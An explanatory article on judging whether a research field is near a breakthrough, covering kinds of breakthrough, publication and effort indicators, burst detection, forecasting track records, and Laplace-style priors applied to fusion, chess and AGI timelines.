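# Judging whether a research field is near a breakthrough from its history of effort, results and attention

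## What does it mean for a field to be near a breakthrough?

Forecasting a breakthrough means estimating how likely a research field is to make a major advance within a stated period. Funders, governments and laboratories make such estimates, often without writing them down, whenever they decide whether to enter a field, regulate it or leave it alone. Most of their evidence is historical: how long people have worked on the problem, what they have spent and published, how well their best systems perform, and how much newspapers write about the work. Some people study this question to predict how artificial intelligence (AI) will develop. Because AI is a young field, they also study older technologies such as ships, explosives and aircraft.

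Calling a field near a breakthrough means claiming that some event has a good chance of happening before some date, and nobody can check the claim without knowing which event and which date. "Fusion is close" can never turn out false because it specifies neither. A checkable prediction would be "By the end of 2012 a laser will set off a fusion reaction that releases more energy than the laser put in", which turned out to be false. The National Ignition Facility, a bank of 192 lasers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, had planned to reach that goal by 2012 and missed it, according to Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion* (2021).

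### Three kinds of breakthrough

People use the word "breakthrough" for at least three kinds of event. Each concerns a *performance metric*, which measures how well the best available system does the task researchers in the field want to solve.

- In a *threshold crossing*, steady progress passes a level that makes the technology useful or famous.
- In a *discontinuity*, the metric jumps far above its past trend.
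- In a *change of slope*, the rate of progress rises and stays higher, with or without a jump.

Suppose researchers score their best system out of 100 each year, and customers will buy it once it reaches 50. Here are ten years of invented scores for each kind of event.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossing | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
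| Discontinuity | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 60 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Change of slope | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 36 | 42 | 48 | 54 |

An observer can forecast when the score will cross the threshold by extending the trend. In year 4 the score is 35, which is 15 points below the threshold, and it rises 5 points a year, so it should cross in year 7. Customers who first hear of the technology in year 7 may think the progress was sudden, though the score rose by the same 5 points that year as in every other.

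Computer chess followed roughly this course. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, found no jump in the best chess program's rating between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years of earlier progress. Yet in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and the press covered the match heavily.

The method works only if the forecaster knows where the threshold lies. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the best program's rating did not pass the best human's until 2006. That was nine years after a machine first beat the world champion in a match, so the right forecast depends on which event counts as the threshold.

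Extending the trend fails for the discontinuity. In year 6 a forecaster would expect a score of 32 the next year and 50 in year 16, and then the system scores 60. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases, measures a jump of this sort in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new score − last score) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last score

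For the invented series, this gives (60 − 30) ÷ 2 − 1, or 14 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything bigger large. The formula subtracts the elapsed years, so under the rules in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a metric that stands still for a century and then makes up exactly the missing progress overnight has not had a discontinuity.

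Nuclear weapons are the best-known real case. AI Impacts estimates that they increased the energy released per unit weight of explosive by roughly as much as 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. Nobody could have predicted that from a chart of chemical explosives, but theory and experiment gave physicists grounds to expect it.

AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar from the same weapons, though it calls the evidence weak. It gives a possible reason in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can). Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but buyers would pay much more for the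 much better gun. AI Impacts offers this as theory and does not know how well the facts support it. If it holds, a known threshold in usefulness can cause a discontinuity in a technical metric by attracting so much work.

The change of slope is also hard to recognize early. Its first six scores are the same as those of the discontinuity, so in year 6 nobody could tell the two futures apart from the scores. The year 7 score of 36 helps little, because it is only two years ahead of the trend and real measurements can easily scatter that much. AI Impacts generally starts a new, faster trend only at its third point, which guards against mistaking one good year for a new pace but delays recognizing a real change. In the invented field, the change of slope brings the useful score forward from year 16 to year 10.

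A jump and a change of slope can also happen together. In 1987 a new material raised the record temperature for superconductivity (the conduction of electricity without resistance) by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the record began rising by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports both changes for AI models that reason step by step before answering, on three of the four metrics it examined.

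Laser fusion made a larger jump in yield more than a year before it produced more energy than the laser delivered. In August 2021 the National Ignition Facility raised its record yield nearly eightfold, from 170 kilojoules to 1.3 megajoules, which was still short of the 1.9 megajoules of laser energy. On 5 December 2022 a shot yielded about 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light (*National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone*, Physics Today, 2022). The US energy secretary announced this result rather than the earlier one, although it was less than two and a half times the previous record.

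Fusion, like chess, has more than one threshold. The 2021 shot had released about five times the energy that the fuel capsule absorbed. The 2022 shot released only about 1% of the energy that the laser drew from the grid, so the field was still far from a fusion power station.

What people should do now depends on what kind of event lies ahead and when it is likely to happen. A funder who expects a threshold crossing in three years can pay for the remaining work, while one who thinks it is twenty years away may do better to buy instruments and train students. Legislators have time to draft rules for a technology that approaches at a steady pace, but if it arrives in a jump, they will have only the powers they already hold. The distinction matters even more in AI safety. AI Impacts argues that if advanced AI arrives through a large discontinuity, it is more likely to shift power, to come sooner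 than predicted and to be dangerous. Researchers should then study how to prepare and how to get a warning, and spend less time estimating when present trends will reach human level. However, preparing for a jump that never comes would take people and money away from problems already in view.

### Effort, output and attention

Good performance data are often missing, so observers turn to records of effort, output and attention. *Effort* is the researchers, money and, in AI, computation that go into a field in a given year. *Cumulative effort* is the total since the field began. *Output* is the countable work researchers produce, such as papers, patents and code. *Attention* is press coverage, web searches and public talk. People often treat a rise in any of these as a rise in performance, but each can change independently of performance and of the others.

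The National Ignition Facility cost $3.5 billion and did not achieve ignition in its first three years of experiments. The laboratory fired fewer fusion shots after 2012, and the record yields came later. Michael Campbell, who once led the facility's construction, credited the 2022 result to four or five years of improvements to the capsules and to the understanding of the small cylinder that holds them. Yearly effort on ignition had fallen, but cumulative effort and what the staff had learned from it kept growing.

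The number of papers a field publishes is loosely connected to its performance because it includes papers about failed attempts. A laboratory that tries thirty capsule designs can publish thirty papers without improving its best result. The number also rises if universities reward publication more, and falls if companies start keeping their methods secret.

Deep Blue brought chess a burst of attention without a matching jump in the ratings. Weather forecasting is closer to the reverse, since someone who followed it through headlines could have missed one of the more useful scientific advances of the period. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, found that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast had become as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. They attributed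 this to a steady accumulation of knowledge and technology, mostly without "the aura of fundamental physics breakthroughs".

A field's performance record can be misleading without its effort record. AI Impacts gives the example of eight-foot unicorns made of marshmallow, whose number might shoot up if one rich person took an interest. Nobody had been trying to make them before, so the jump would reflect new effort, not a change in the underlying technology. The same thing happens in research when a large laboratory turns to a test that everyone had ignored.

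### Two histories and their opposite readings

Two fields that haven't solved their main problems can have very different histories. In one, many groups have worked along several lines for forty years. In the other, hardly anyone worked until three years ago, but effort, output and attention have since *surged*, meaning they have grown much faster than they did earlier in that field.

Some people think the forty-year field is overdue for a breakthrough because so much work must have ruled out most of the dead ends. Others think it is stuck, because if able people have failed for that long, the problem is probably harder than it looked. People also disagree about the three-year field. Some think a breakthrough is about to happen, since money and talent go where insiders see an opening, while others see hype, with investors and journalists copying one another.

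Laser fusion has attracted both confident optimism and confident pessimism. Work on it began soon after the invention of the laser in 1960. When the National Ignition Facility opened in 2009, its scientists expected ignition within two years. In 2016 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that funds the facility, doubted that the laser could ever achieve it. Ignition came in 2022, about eleven years later than the scientists had expected and six years after the agency expressed its doubts. Both groups knew the field and still misjudged the date badly, though one case cannot show whether optimists or pessimists are usually right.

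Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* raises another difficulty for the "overdue" reading. People discover the full size of some problems, such as self-driving cars, only as they solve parts of them, so progress raises the estimate of how much remains. In the invented field above, this would be like learning in year 6 that customers won't accept a score below 70. The scores would be real and still rising, but the goal would be further away than it was the year before.

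### Base rates, reference classes and likelihood ratios

"Overdue", "stuck", "about to happen" and "hype" are all guesses about how fields with similar histories usually turn out. Testing these guesses requires three ideas from probability, which can all be explained with the example of a late train.

A commuter wants to know whether the 8:15 train will be late. It was late on 10 of the last 100 weekdays, so the *base rate*, which is how often the event has happened among comparable cases, is 10%. The 100 weekdays are the *reference class*, the set of cases she treats as comparable. If it is snowing, she could instead use the narrower class of snowy weekdays. The train was late on 4 of the last 8 of those, which gives a base rate of 50%, though from only eight cases.

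If we leave the snow aside, the odds that her train is late are 1 to 9. At 8:10 she finds the platform crowded. She knows from experience that it is crowded on 60% of the days when the train is late and 20% of the days when it is on time. The *likelihood ratio* is 60 ÷ 20, or 3, so a crowd is three times as likely when the train is late as when it is on time. She multiplies the odds by this ratio to get 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. Counting days gives the same answer. Out of 100 days, the platform is crowded on 6 late days and 18 punctual days, so the train is late on 6 of the 24 crowded days. Seeing the crowd raises her estimate of the chance of a late train from 10% to 25%, but the train is still probably on time.

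For a research field, the hypothesis is that a breakthrough will come within five years, and the evidence is a surge in attention. Magazine covers support the hypothesis only to the extent that they appear more often before breakthroughs than before disappointments. If journalists write just as much about fields that go on to stall, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of a breakthrough don't change, however many covers there are.

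To judge whether AGI will arrive with a jump, AI Impacts starts from the frequency of large discontinuities across all technologies, which it considers very low, and then asks whether any argument about AI in particular justifies a higher figure. For that first step, it deliberately looked for technologies that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats the share it found as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

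The two steps can also overlap, so that the same evidence is counted twice. If the commuter starts from snowy weekdays, her 50% already includes the effect of snow, and she cannot adjust for it again. Likewise, a forecaster who uses "fields with a recent surge in effort" as the reference class has already counted the surge and needs other evidence to move the odds.

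## Is the effort long-standing or a recent surge?

A research field can be forty years old and still have received most of its effort in the past ten years. This happens whenever effort grows by a steady percentage for long enough, because each recent year then receives much more effort than each early one.

Suppose effort has always grown at a yearly rate g, so that g is 0.11 for growth of 11% a year. T years ago, yearly effort was smaller than it is today by a factor of (1 + g)^T. Cumulative effort was smaller by the same factor, because each year in the old total was that much smaller than the matching year in today's total. Work more than T years old therefore makes up (1 + g)^(−T) of the total, and the rest is recent:

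share of cumulative effort from the last T years = 1 − (1 + g)^(−T)

At 11% a year, half of all effort falls in the last 6.6 years and 65% in the last ten.

| Growth per year | Years that hold the latest half of all effort | Share from the last ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 26% |
| 5% | 14.2 | 39% |
| 11% | 6.6 | 65% |
| 26% | 3.0 | 90% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 99.9% |

The formula assumes the field had no beginning, so for a field that began A years ago, the share has to be divided by 1 − (1 + g)^(−A). In a forty-year-old field, this correction raises the ten-year share only from 65% to 66% at 11% growth, but from 26% to 37% at 3% growth. With or without this correction, most of the "forty years of failure" in a fast-growing field happened in the last decade, which affects what we can infer from those failures about the odds of success.

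An observer needs to know both how much of a field's work is recent and whether its growth has sped up, because a field can have a large share of recent papers without having surged. For example, two forty-year-old fields might each publish 1,000 papers this year. The first has grown by 11% every year. The second published 100 papers a year for 37 years and then grew tenfold in three. Only the second has surged, but a smaller share of its papers come from the last ten years (44%, compared with 66% in the first).

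### What each indicator counts

Hardly anyone records the total effort in a field, so observers count papers, researchers, references and grants instead. Each of these counts can make an old effort look new or hide a real surge.

The usual first measure of effort is the number of papers per year. Papers are output, but they track effort fairly well as long as researchers publish at a constant rate. Almost every topic grows by this count, however, because the literature as a whole is growing. Medline, the main US database of biomedical research, took in 274,000 citable works in 1979 and 774,000 in 2021, growing by about 2.5% a year. A topic that kept the same share of the database would have nearly tripled its papers. Ofer, Kaufman and Linial (2023), in *What's next?*, therefore divide each topic's papers by all the papers of that year.

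Paper counts for the most recent years are also too low at first, because databases add some papers late. In *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) built their first map of science from papers published between 1996 and 2012, including 2.17 million from 2012. After several years of late additions, the count for 2012 had risen 11%, to 2.42 million. Anyone who counts too early can miss a surge of that size. In small fields, chance is the bigger problem, because a topic that goes from five papers to seven in three years has grown by more than 8% a year.

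Counting newcomers should detect a surge in effort more directly, because a surge usually draws people from elsewhere, but it can overstate how new the effort is when those people have already worked on related topics. Klavans and colleagues describe how large numbers of researchers moved into graphene from work on carbon nanotubes, single crystals and electronic properties after researchers found a practical way to make it in 2004. These newcomers brought their equipment and experience, so a count of first-time graphene authors would make the effort look newer than it was. Klavans and colleagues had no indicator for people entering or leaving a community, and they call this gap a promising area for research.

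Another clue is the age of the papers that researchers cite. Staudt, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *High-impact and transformative science (HITS) metrics*, use it as a sign that new work is displacing old work, and they point to earlier evidence that the age of cited work falls during scientific revolutions. It also falls in any field that grows quickly, because more of the papers available to cite are recent. To reduce this problem, Klavans and colleagues compare each community with its own previous ten years. This comparison does not rule out fads. Staudt and colleagues warn that their measures depend on scientists' opinions at the time, so a fad can look like transformative work, especially in the most recent years.

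Review articles, which summarize other people's research, are harder to interpret. Ofer and colleagues found that declining topics have an excess of reviews, while fast-growing topics have relatively few. However, *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* lists a high presence of reviews and similar articles among the most useful signs that a topic will lead to a new therapy. Both can be true if a topic is most useful to doctors after its fastest growth is over. How to interpret the share of reviews therefore depends on what one wants to predict.

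Grants come earlier than papers. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, compared the grants of eight European and American funders with a list of biomedical topics whose literature later grew quickly. (Gracia has a financial interest in Loxyn, a French company that sells lists of emerging topics.) When a funder supported a topic before Gracia's software detected it, the grant typically came two to five years earlier. But the funders also supported many topics whose literature did not grow quickly. Of the candidate topics that five large public funders already supported, 21% to 27% tripled their yearly papers within three years and reached at least 100, compared with 20% of all candidates. An early grant is thus only weak evidence of a coming surge in papers, at least when one matches grants to topics by name, as Gracia did.

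Grant dates can mislead too, by making an effort look older than it is. Gracia at first dated each US National Institutes of Health (NIH) project by its first year but searched the text of its later renewals. A project that began in 2010 could therefore appear to have used a phrase that year even if its leaders added it in 2020. When he dated each yearly record separately, the NIH's typical lead fell from 88 months to 58.

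That mistake is one example of how names change at different times from the work they describe. Librarians index biomedical papers with an official list of subject headings, and Gracia found a new heading that already had 1,411 papers attached on its first day. A chart of that heading makes the field look as if it began suddenly, when old work had only been given a new label. A heading can also appear years after a field starts to grow. Gracia dates the rise of spatial transcriptomics, a way of mapping which genes are active across a piece of tissue, to December 2018, but its official heading dates only from January 2026.

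Abbreviations cause similar errors. An automatic service that labels biomedical papers by concept labelled "SOF" as sofosbuvir, a hepatitis drug first described in 2010. The same letters had meant synthetic oviductal fluid in reproductive biology since the 1970s. When Gracia traced the drug's early history, he found that 26 of the 34 records under its name were false. He recommends reading the oldest papers in any such collection. Someone who suspects that a "new" field is older work under a fashionable name can also check what its researchers were publishing five years before.

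### How burst detection works

Burst detection is a standard way to find surges in a stream of documents. Kleinberg, in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, started from the idea that a new topic announces itself through a "burst of activity", in which certain words suddenly become much more common. In its simplest form, his method assumes that a topic is always in one of two states, ordinary or bursting, and looks for the most plausible history of switches between them. For yearly counts it works like this:

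1. Count the papers on the topic and the papers of every kind in each year.
2. Calculate the topic's average share over the whole period. This is the expected share in the ordinary state. Multiply it by a chosen number, often 2, to get the expected share in a burst.
3. For each year, calculate how probable the actual count would be in each state. The negative logarithm of that probability is the cost of assigning the year to that state, so a poor fit is expensive.
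4. Charge extra for every switch from ordinary to bursting. The charge is usually the natural logarithm of the number of years, multiplied by a setting that controls how cautious the method is. Switching back is free.
5. Choose the history with the lowest total cost.

Suppose a conference publishes 1,000 papers a year, and a topic has 10 of them in each of the first seven years, then 25, 30 and 25 in the next three. The topic's average share is 1.5%, so the burst share is twice that, 3%. The ordinary state fits each of the first seven years better, by 8.3 in log-likelihood. The burst state fits the last three years better, by 2.4, 5.9 and 2.4, a total of about 10.6. That exceeds the penalty for entering a burst, which is 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) with the caution setting at 1, so the best-scoring history has a burst in the last three years.

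The entry charge keeps the method from treating every above-average year as a burst. If the topic had 10 papers a year in nine of the years and 18 in the other, calling the 18-paper year a burst would save only 1.7, which is less than the charge. A larger chance increase would still be labelled a burst. PyPI's *burst detection*, the documentation for a software package that handles this kind of data, warns that the method is sensitive to noise and describes an option to smooth the counts first.

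A more basic problem is that the method can mistake steady growth for a surge, because it compares each year with the topic's average share of the database rather than with the topic's earlier growth. Suppose the database's total size stays fixed. The steady field described above has 1,000 papers this year, four times its forty-year average of about 250, so the method would mark roughly the last ten years as a burst, even though the field's growth rate never changed. To find a surge beyond steady growth, one has to project the field's earlier growth forward and look for years well above that projection.

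Fast growth is also only one part of what people usually mean by an emerging technology. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, give five criteria:

- It is radically new.
- It grows relatively fast.
- It has a certain coherence that persists over time.
- It could have a considerable impact on society and the economy.
- Its future is still uncertain and ambiguous.

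Paper counts can show growth, and citation patterns can show whether a body of work is coherent. Neither can establish a technology's impact, because by this definition most of it lies in the future. If the technology's importance were already clear from a chart, it would no longer fully meet the last criterion.

### AI publication counts

AI can look like a long-standing effort or a recent surge, depending on what one counts. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics, counts about 80,150 AI publications in the natural sciences in 2025, up 26% from 2024. If output had always grown by 26% a year, half of all such papers would be less than three years old.

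One year's growth cannot show whether this is a surge. According to the same report, AI made up between 5.8% and 8.8% of research output in 2025, depending on the science, up from less than 1% in 2010. Its share therefore grew by at least 12% to 16% a year on average. The 26% is higher, but it measures growth in the number of papers, which also rises when science as a whole expands. The 2010 share may also have been far below 1%, in which case the average growth in share was faster than 12% to 16%. The figures are consistent with rapid growth since 2010, but they don't show that it has sped up. They also include papers by chemists and astronomers who use AI, along with papers by people trying to improve it, so they measure the spread of AI through science better than the effort to advance it.

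The effort in AI is much more recent when measured by computation than by careers. Stanford HAI estimates that the computing power behind notable AI models has multiplied by about 3.3 every year since 2022. If developers' use of computation grew at the same rate, the formula puts about 70% of all the computation ever used for AI in the last year and about 91% in the last two. By this measure the effort would be almost entirely new, even though people have worked on AI since the middle of the twentieth century. Whether careers or computation is the better measure depends on how much each contributes to progress.

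Papers are becoming a poorer guide to effort at the leading AI companies, which can double their staff while publishing less. Industry now produces over 90% of notable AI models, and its developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model).

AI tools instead raise the counts by making output easier to produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that such tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. A surge in the amount of code can therefore greatly overstate the growth in finished products.

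Tools that help to write papers could inflate paper counts in the same way. Gracia had AI agents run measurements and draft his preprint, which gives some idea of how much labour they can take over, but the size of the effect can't be estimated from one case. If every author wrote 30% more papers, a field with no new people would seem to have grown by 30%. Dividing by the total number of papers across all fields corrects for this only if every field uses the tools equally, and AI researchers probably adopted them sooner than most. For recent years, the number of people publishing in a field is probably a more reliable measure of effort than the number of papers.

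### Do publication records forecast anything?

They forecast future publications moderately well. The best-known standard comes from a program called FUSE, which the research agency of the US intelligence services (IARPA) ran from 2011 to 2017 to get early warning of new technologies. Its managers needed a pass mark that officials would understand, and they took it from weather forecasting. Forecasters who warn of a major storm three days ahead are right about one time in three, and they miss about half of the storms that come. For every 100 storms, that means 150 warnings, of which 50 are right and 100 are false alarms, and another 50 storms that nobody predicted. The *critical success index* divides the correct warnings by the sum of correct warnings, false alarms and misses:

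50 ÷ (50 + 100 + 50) = 25%

Klavans and colleagues, one of whom had been FUSE's founding manager, tried to reach 25% for all of science. They used the citations between tens of millions of papers to sort them into about 100,000 research communities. They tried to predict which communities would increase their share of all papers by more than 8% a year over the next three years. Their formula combined how recently a community's share had peaked, how new its papers were, whether it had begun to cite younger work, and how many of its papers appeared in leading journals.

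Among communities with at least 20 papers a year, the formula passed in six of nine broad fields. In computing, where about 5% of communities grew that fast, 43% of the forecasts were right and they included 65% of the fast growers, for an index of about 35%. That is a good result, but the test was easier than real forecasting. In each field, Klavans and colleagues made one and a half times as many forecasts as there turned out to be fast growers, a number that a forecaster working in real time would not know.

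The year in which a community's share peaked was, by itself, a strong predictor of exceptional growth. Of the communities whose share was at its highest in 2013, 18% went on to grow exceptionally, compared with 7% of those that had peaked one year earlier and under 2% of those that had peaked two years earlier. Of the 13,150 communities that had peaked more than five years earlier, only four grew exceptionally. Fields that are gaining papers tend to keep gaining them, and fields in long decline almost never recover quickly. These figures are strong evidence against the idea that an old, quiet field is "overdue" for a surge in papers, though a breakthrough could still come without such a surge beforehand.

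Klavans and colleagues also published a list of ten AI-related communities that they expected to grow exceptionally after 2018, including image captioning and hate speech detection. They said they would score the list once they had data through 2021. Gracia looked for the score but did not find it.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) had more modest success in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*. They settled on four warning signs using data from 2017 to 2021 before testing them on jumps in AI research topics from 2023 to 2025. The signs appeared before 63% of the jumps. When they appeared, a jump followed 27% of the time, compared with 13.5% for all topics, a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. The warnings are therefore useful, but nearly three out of four were false.

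Ofer and colleagues predicted whether a topic's share of papers would rise or fall over five years and were right 88% of the time. Most of their 125 topics rose, so always guessing "up" would have been right 70% of the time. They took some of the topics from a list of emerging technologies, which partly explains why so many rose.

All of these forecasts concern papers. In the most relevant study here, *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research*, Davis, Busse and colleagues (2025) tried to predict breakthroughs themselves. The group, which includes researchers from the NIH's own analysis office, linked papers that tend to be cited together. As Townson (2026) explains in *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?*, they rebuilt this network for every year from 1981 to 2017, using only papers that existed at the time, and followed clusters of papers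 as they split and merged. The feature that best distinguished clusters that led to prize-winning discoveries was a high percentage of papers that had not been in the cluster the year before. These clusters also merged with others more often.

The researchers studied 21 past breakthroughs that had won major prizes. The signal appeared on average more than five years before the papers announcing the discovery, and sometimes as much as twelve. When they searched two four-year periods, 1994 to 1997 and 2014 to 2017, they found 18 clusters with the signal. Sixteen have since won a major award, one is a known false alarm, and one is still undecided.

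Davis and colleagues already knew which discoveries had won prizes when they developed the signal, so forecasts made today may not do as well. Schneider and Costas (2015) also point out, in *Identifying potential 'breakthrough' publications using refined citation analyses*, that heavily cited work tends to win prizes, so using citations to predict prizes can be partly circular. Davis and colleagues relied largely on citations for their signal and used prizes to define success. The NIH now advertises the method as a way to find topics that will produce a breakthrough within two to twelve years. Even if that is right, the method doesn't distinguish a breakthrough that is almost here from one more than a decade away. A fair test would need a list of topics published in advance and a date for checking it.

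Gracia's October 2026 preprint proposes such a test for topics in PubMed, a database of about 40 million biomedical records that includes Medline. Its most useful numbers are base rates for changes over three years. The number of papers published per year on a typical topic grew by 18%. This yearly count tripled for only 1.7% of topics and fell by 30% or more for 9.4%, so without other information, a large decline was more than five times as likely as a tripling. But these rates change over time. The share of topics with such a decline rose from 3.6% for forecasts starting in 2017 to 15.8% for those starting in 2022, partly because the surge in COVID-19 papers subsided.

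He also tested burst detection by taking the twenty topics it ranked highest in each of six years. Of those 120 picks, 45 tripled and reached 100 papers a year, compared with about two expected from random picks. Ten shrank by 30% or more, the same as expected from random picks. Topics with bursts were therefore much more likely than random ones to grow a great deal, but no less likely to shrink. Picking the topics with the fastest recent growth worked less well, as 22 tripled and 47 shrank.

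Gracia reports better results for his own detector, with 85 topics that tripled and 3 that shrank. His company keeps the design secret, and he developed the detector knowing how the test cases had turned out, so outsiders cannot yet tell how good it is. He has sealed six lists of predictions, which he will open and score in 2029 and 2030.

Even a perfect score would show only that the detector predicts growth in papers, not scientific truth or technical capability. One of the three topics that count as shrinking is COVID-19, whose literature contracted because the pandemic had passed. The detector could also miss a real advance. In July 2011 PubMed held just eight records on the drug that became sofosbuvir, fewer than the 20-paper minimum that Klavans and colleagues use. Two years later, trials showed that it cured more than 90% of hepatitis C patients, while the older treatment had cured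 about half.

Gracia tested whether an early surge in papers separates drugs that succeed from drugs that fail. He compared how strongly 109 molecules that survived and 16 that failed had stood out in the early literature. In a random pair of one survivor and one failure, the survivor had the stronger early signal 49.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. With only 16 failures, the true figure could plausibly lie between 35% and 65%, so a modest link in either direction remains possible.

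## What do years of failure say about the next ten?

Each year that a field fails to solve its main problem makes it somewhat more likely that the problem is hard. How much the odds of success should fall depends on how hard the problem seemed before anyone tried. Forecasters have several formulas for turning a record of failure into a probability, and the formulas differ mainly in what they assume about that initial difficulty.

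### Laplace's rule and its relatives

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer also works for events that have never happened. *Laplace's rule* treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and starts with every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely.

If we knew p, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)^n. The average of this over all values of p is 1 ÷ (n + 1). By the same reasoning, the average chance of n + m failures in a row is 1 ÷ (n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a field with n failures behind it will fail m more times, which is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). The remainder is the chance that it succeeds:

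chance of success within m more years = m ÷ (n + 1 + m)

After fifty failed years, the chance of success in the next ten is 10 ÷ 61, or about 16%. Each failure lowers the chance for the following year, so no field is ever "overdue" under this rule.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached nearly the same figure without using trials. Suppose a problem has been open for T years, and we are looking at it at a random moment between its start and its solution. It will be solved within t years only if we are in the last t ÷ (T + t) of the whole wait, and the probability of that is t ÷ (T + t). For a problem that has been open for fifty years, the chance of a solution in the next ten is 10 ÷ 60, or 17%. The chance reaches 50% when t equals T, so the same problem has even odds of staying open for another fifty years. The idea that things which have lasted a long time will probably last a long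 time more is also called the Lindy rule.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, arrived at the same formula while fixing a flaw in Laplace's rule. They imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for a decade and want the chance of one in the next. One treats the past decade as a single failed trial and gets 1 in 3, while the other treats it as ten failed one-year trials and gets 10 in 21, or 48%. They disagree because the first began by assuming a 50% chance of an earthquake per decade, while the second assumed 50% for the first year alone, which comes to 91% over a decade. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches t ÷ (T + t), here 50%, and Sevilla and Erdil recommend using that limit.

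The length of a trial hardly matters for an old field. After fifty years of failure, the estimated chance of success in the next ten is 14% if each trial is a decade and 17% if each is a month. Young fields are harder to judge. A field that has failed for three years gets 10 ÷ 13, or 77%, for its next ten, while one that has failed for forty gets 20%. The young field gets a higher estimate only because it has had less time to fail. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule, like Laplace's, does especially badly when success is expected to take a long time and the record is short.

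### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), tried to correct this while keeping the simplicity of Laplace's rule. He wanted to estimate the probability that someone would build AGI by the end of 2036. He imagined a forecaster who knew how much work had gone into AI since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, usually considered the start of the field. The forecaster also knew that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020, but knew nothing about how close researchers had come.

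Laplace's rule, with 64 failed years and 16 to go, gives 16 ÷ 81, or 20%. Davidson did not trust this figure. By the same rule, people at the Dartmouth conference should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. A forecast that starts out far too hopeful is still too hopeful after 64 failures. His replacement has four inputs:

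- The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success one would have given to the first trial, before seeing any failures. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of *virtual successes* expresses how confident one is in that figure. A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success is like having already watched 300 imaginary trials, one of which succeeded. With ten virtual successes it is like having watched 3,000, so a few dozen real failures change the estimate much less.
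- The start date is when failures begin to count.
- The definition of a trial could be a year, or some amount of research or computation.

With a first-trial probability of 1/N and v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1 ÷ (N + n/v). Davidson usually sets v at 1. In that case, the chance of success within m more trials is

m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2. If N is 300, the forecast for 2036 is 16 ÷ 379, or about 4%. The table compares this forecast with the chance the same forecaster would have given the first 16 years of AI research, before seeing any failures.

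| First-trial probability | First 16 years | 2021 to 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Under Laplace's rule, 64 failures greatly lower the forecast. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, they lower it by less than one percentage point, because a forecaster who started there would have given an 82% chance that the first 64 years would all fail. Davidson therefore concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence that it was unlikely by 2036. Someone who put the chance well below 5% must either have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or have used evidence that his method leaves out.

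The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability, which can't be estimated from a field's own failures, so Davidson used reference classes. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Because that list leaves out failures, he assumed a more cautious 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. The historical frequency of technologies that transformed work and society suggested a probability below 1/130, and the record of mathematical conjectures suggested about 1/170. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and called all of these arguments fairly weak.

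One objection is that the start date is arbitrary. People were trying to automate their work long before 1956, while even a very rich buyer couldn't afford a computer with roughly the power of a human brain until around 2000. Davidson replied that the date matters little when the first-trial probability is low, because the failures didn't change the estimate much. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC would lower the forecast to 0.2% if every year counted equally. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the time before 1956 counted as about 139 modern years, and the forecast was 3.1%. His reply is weaker for high first-trial probabilities. At 1/50, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast from 12% to 19%.

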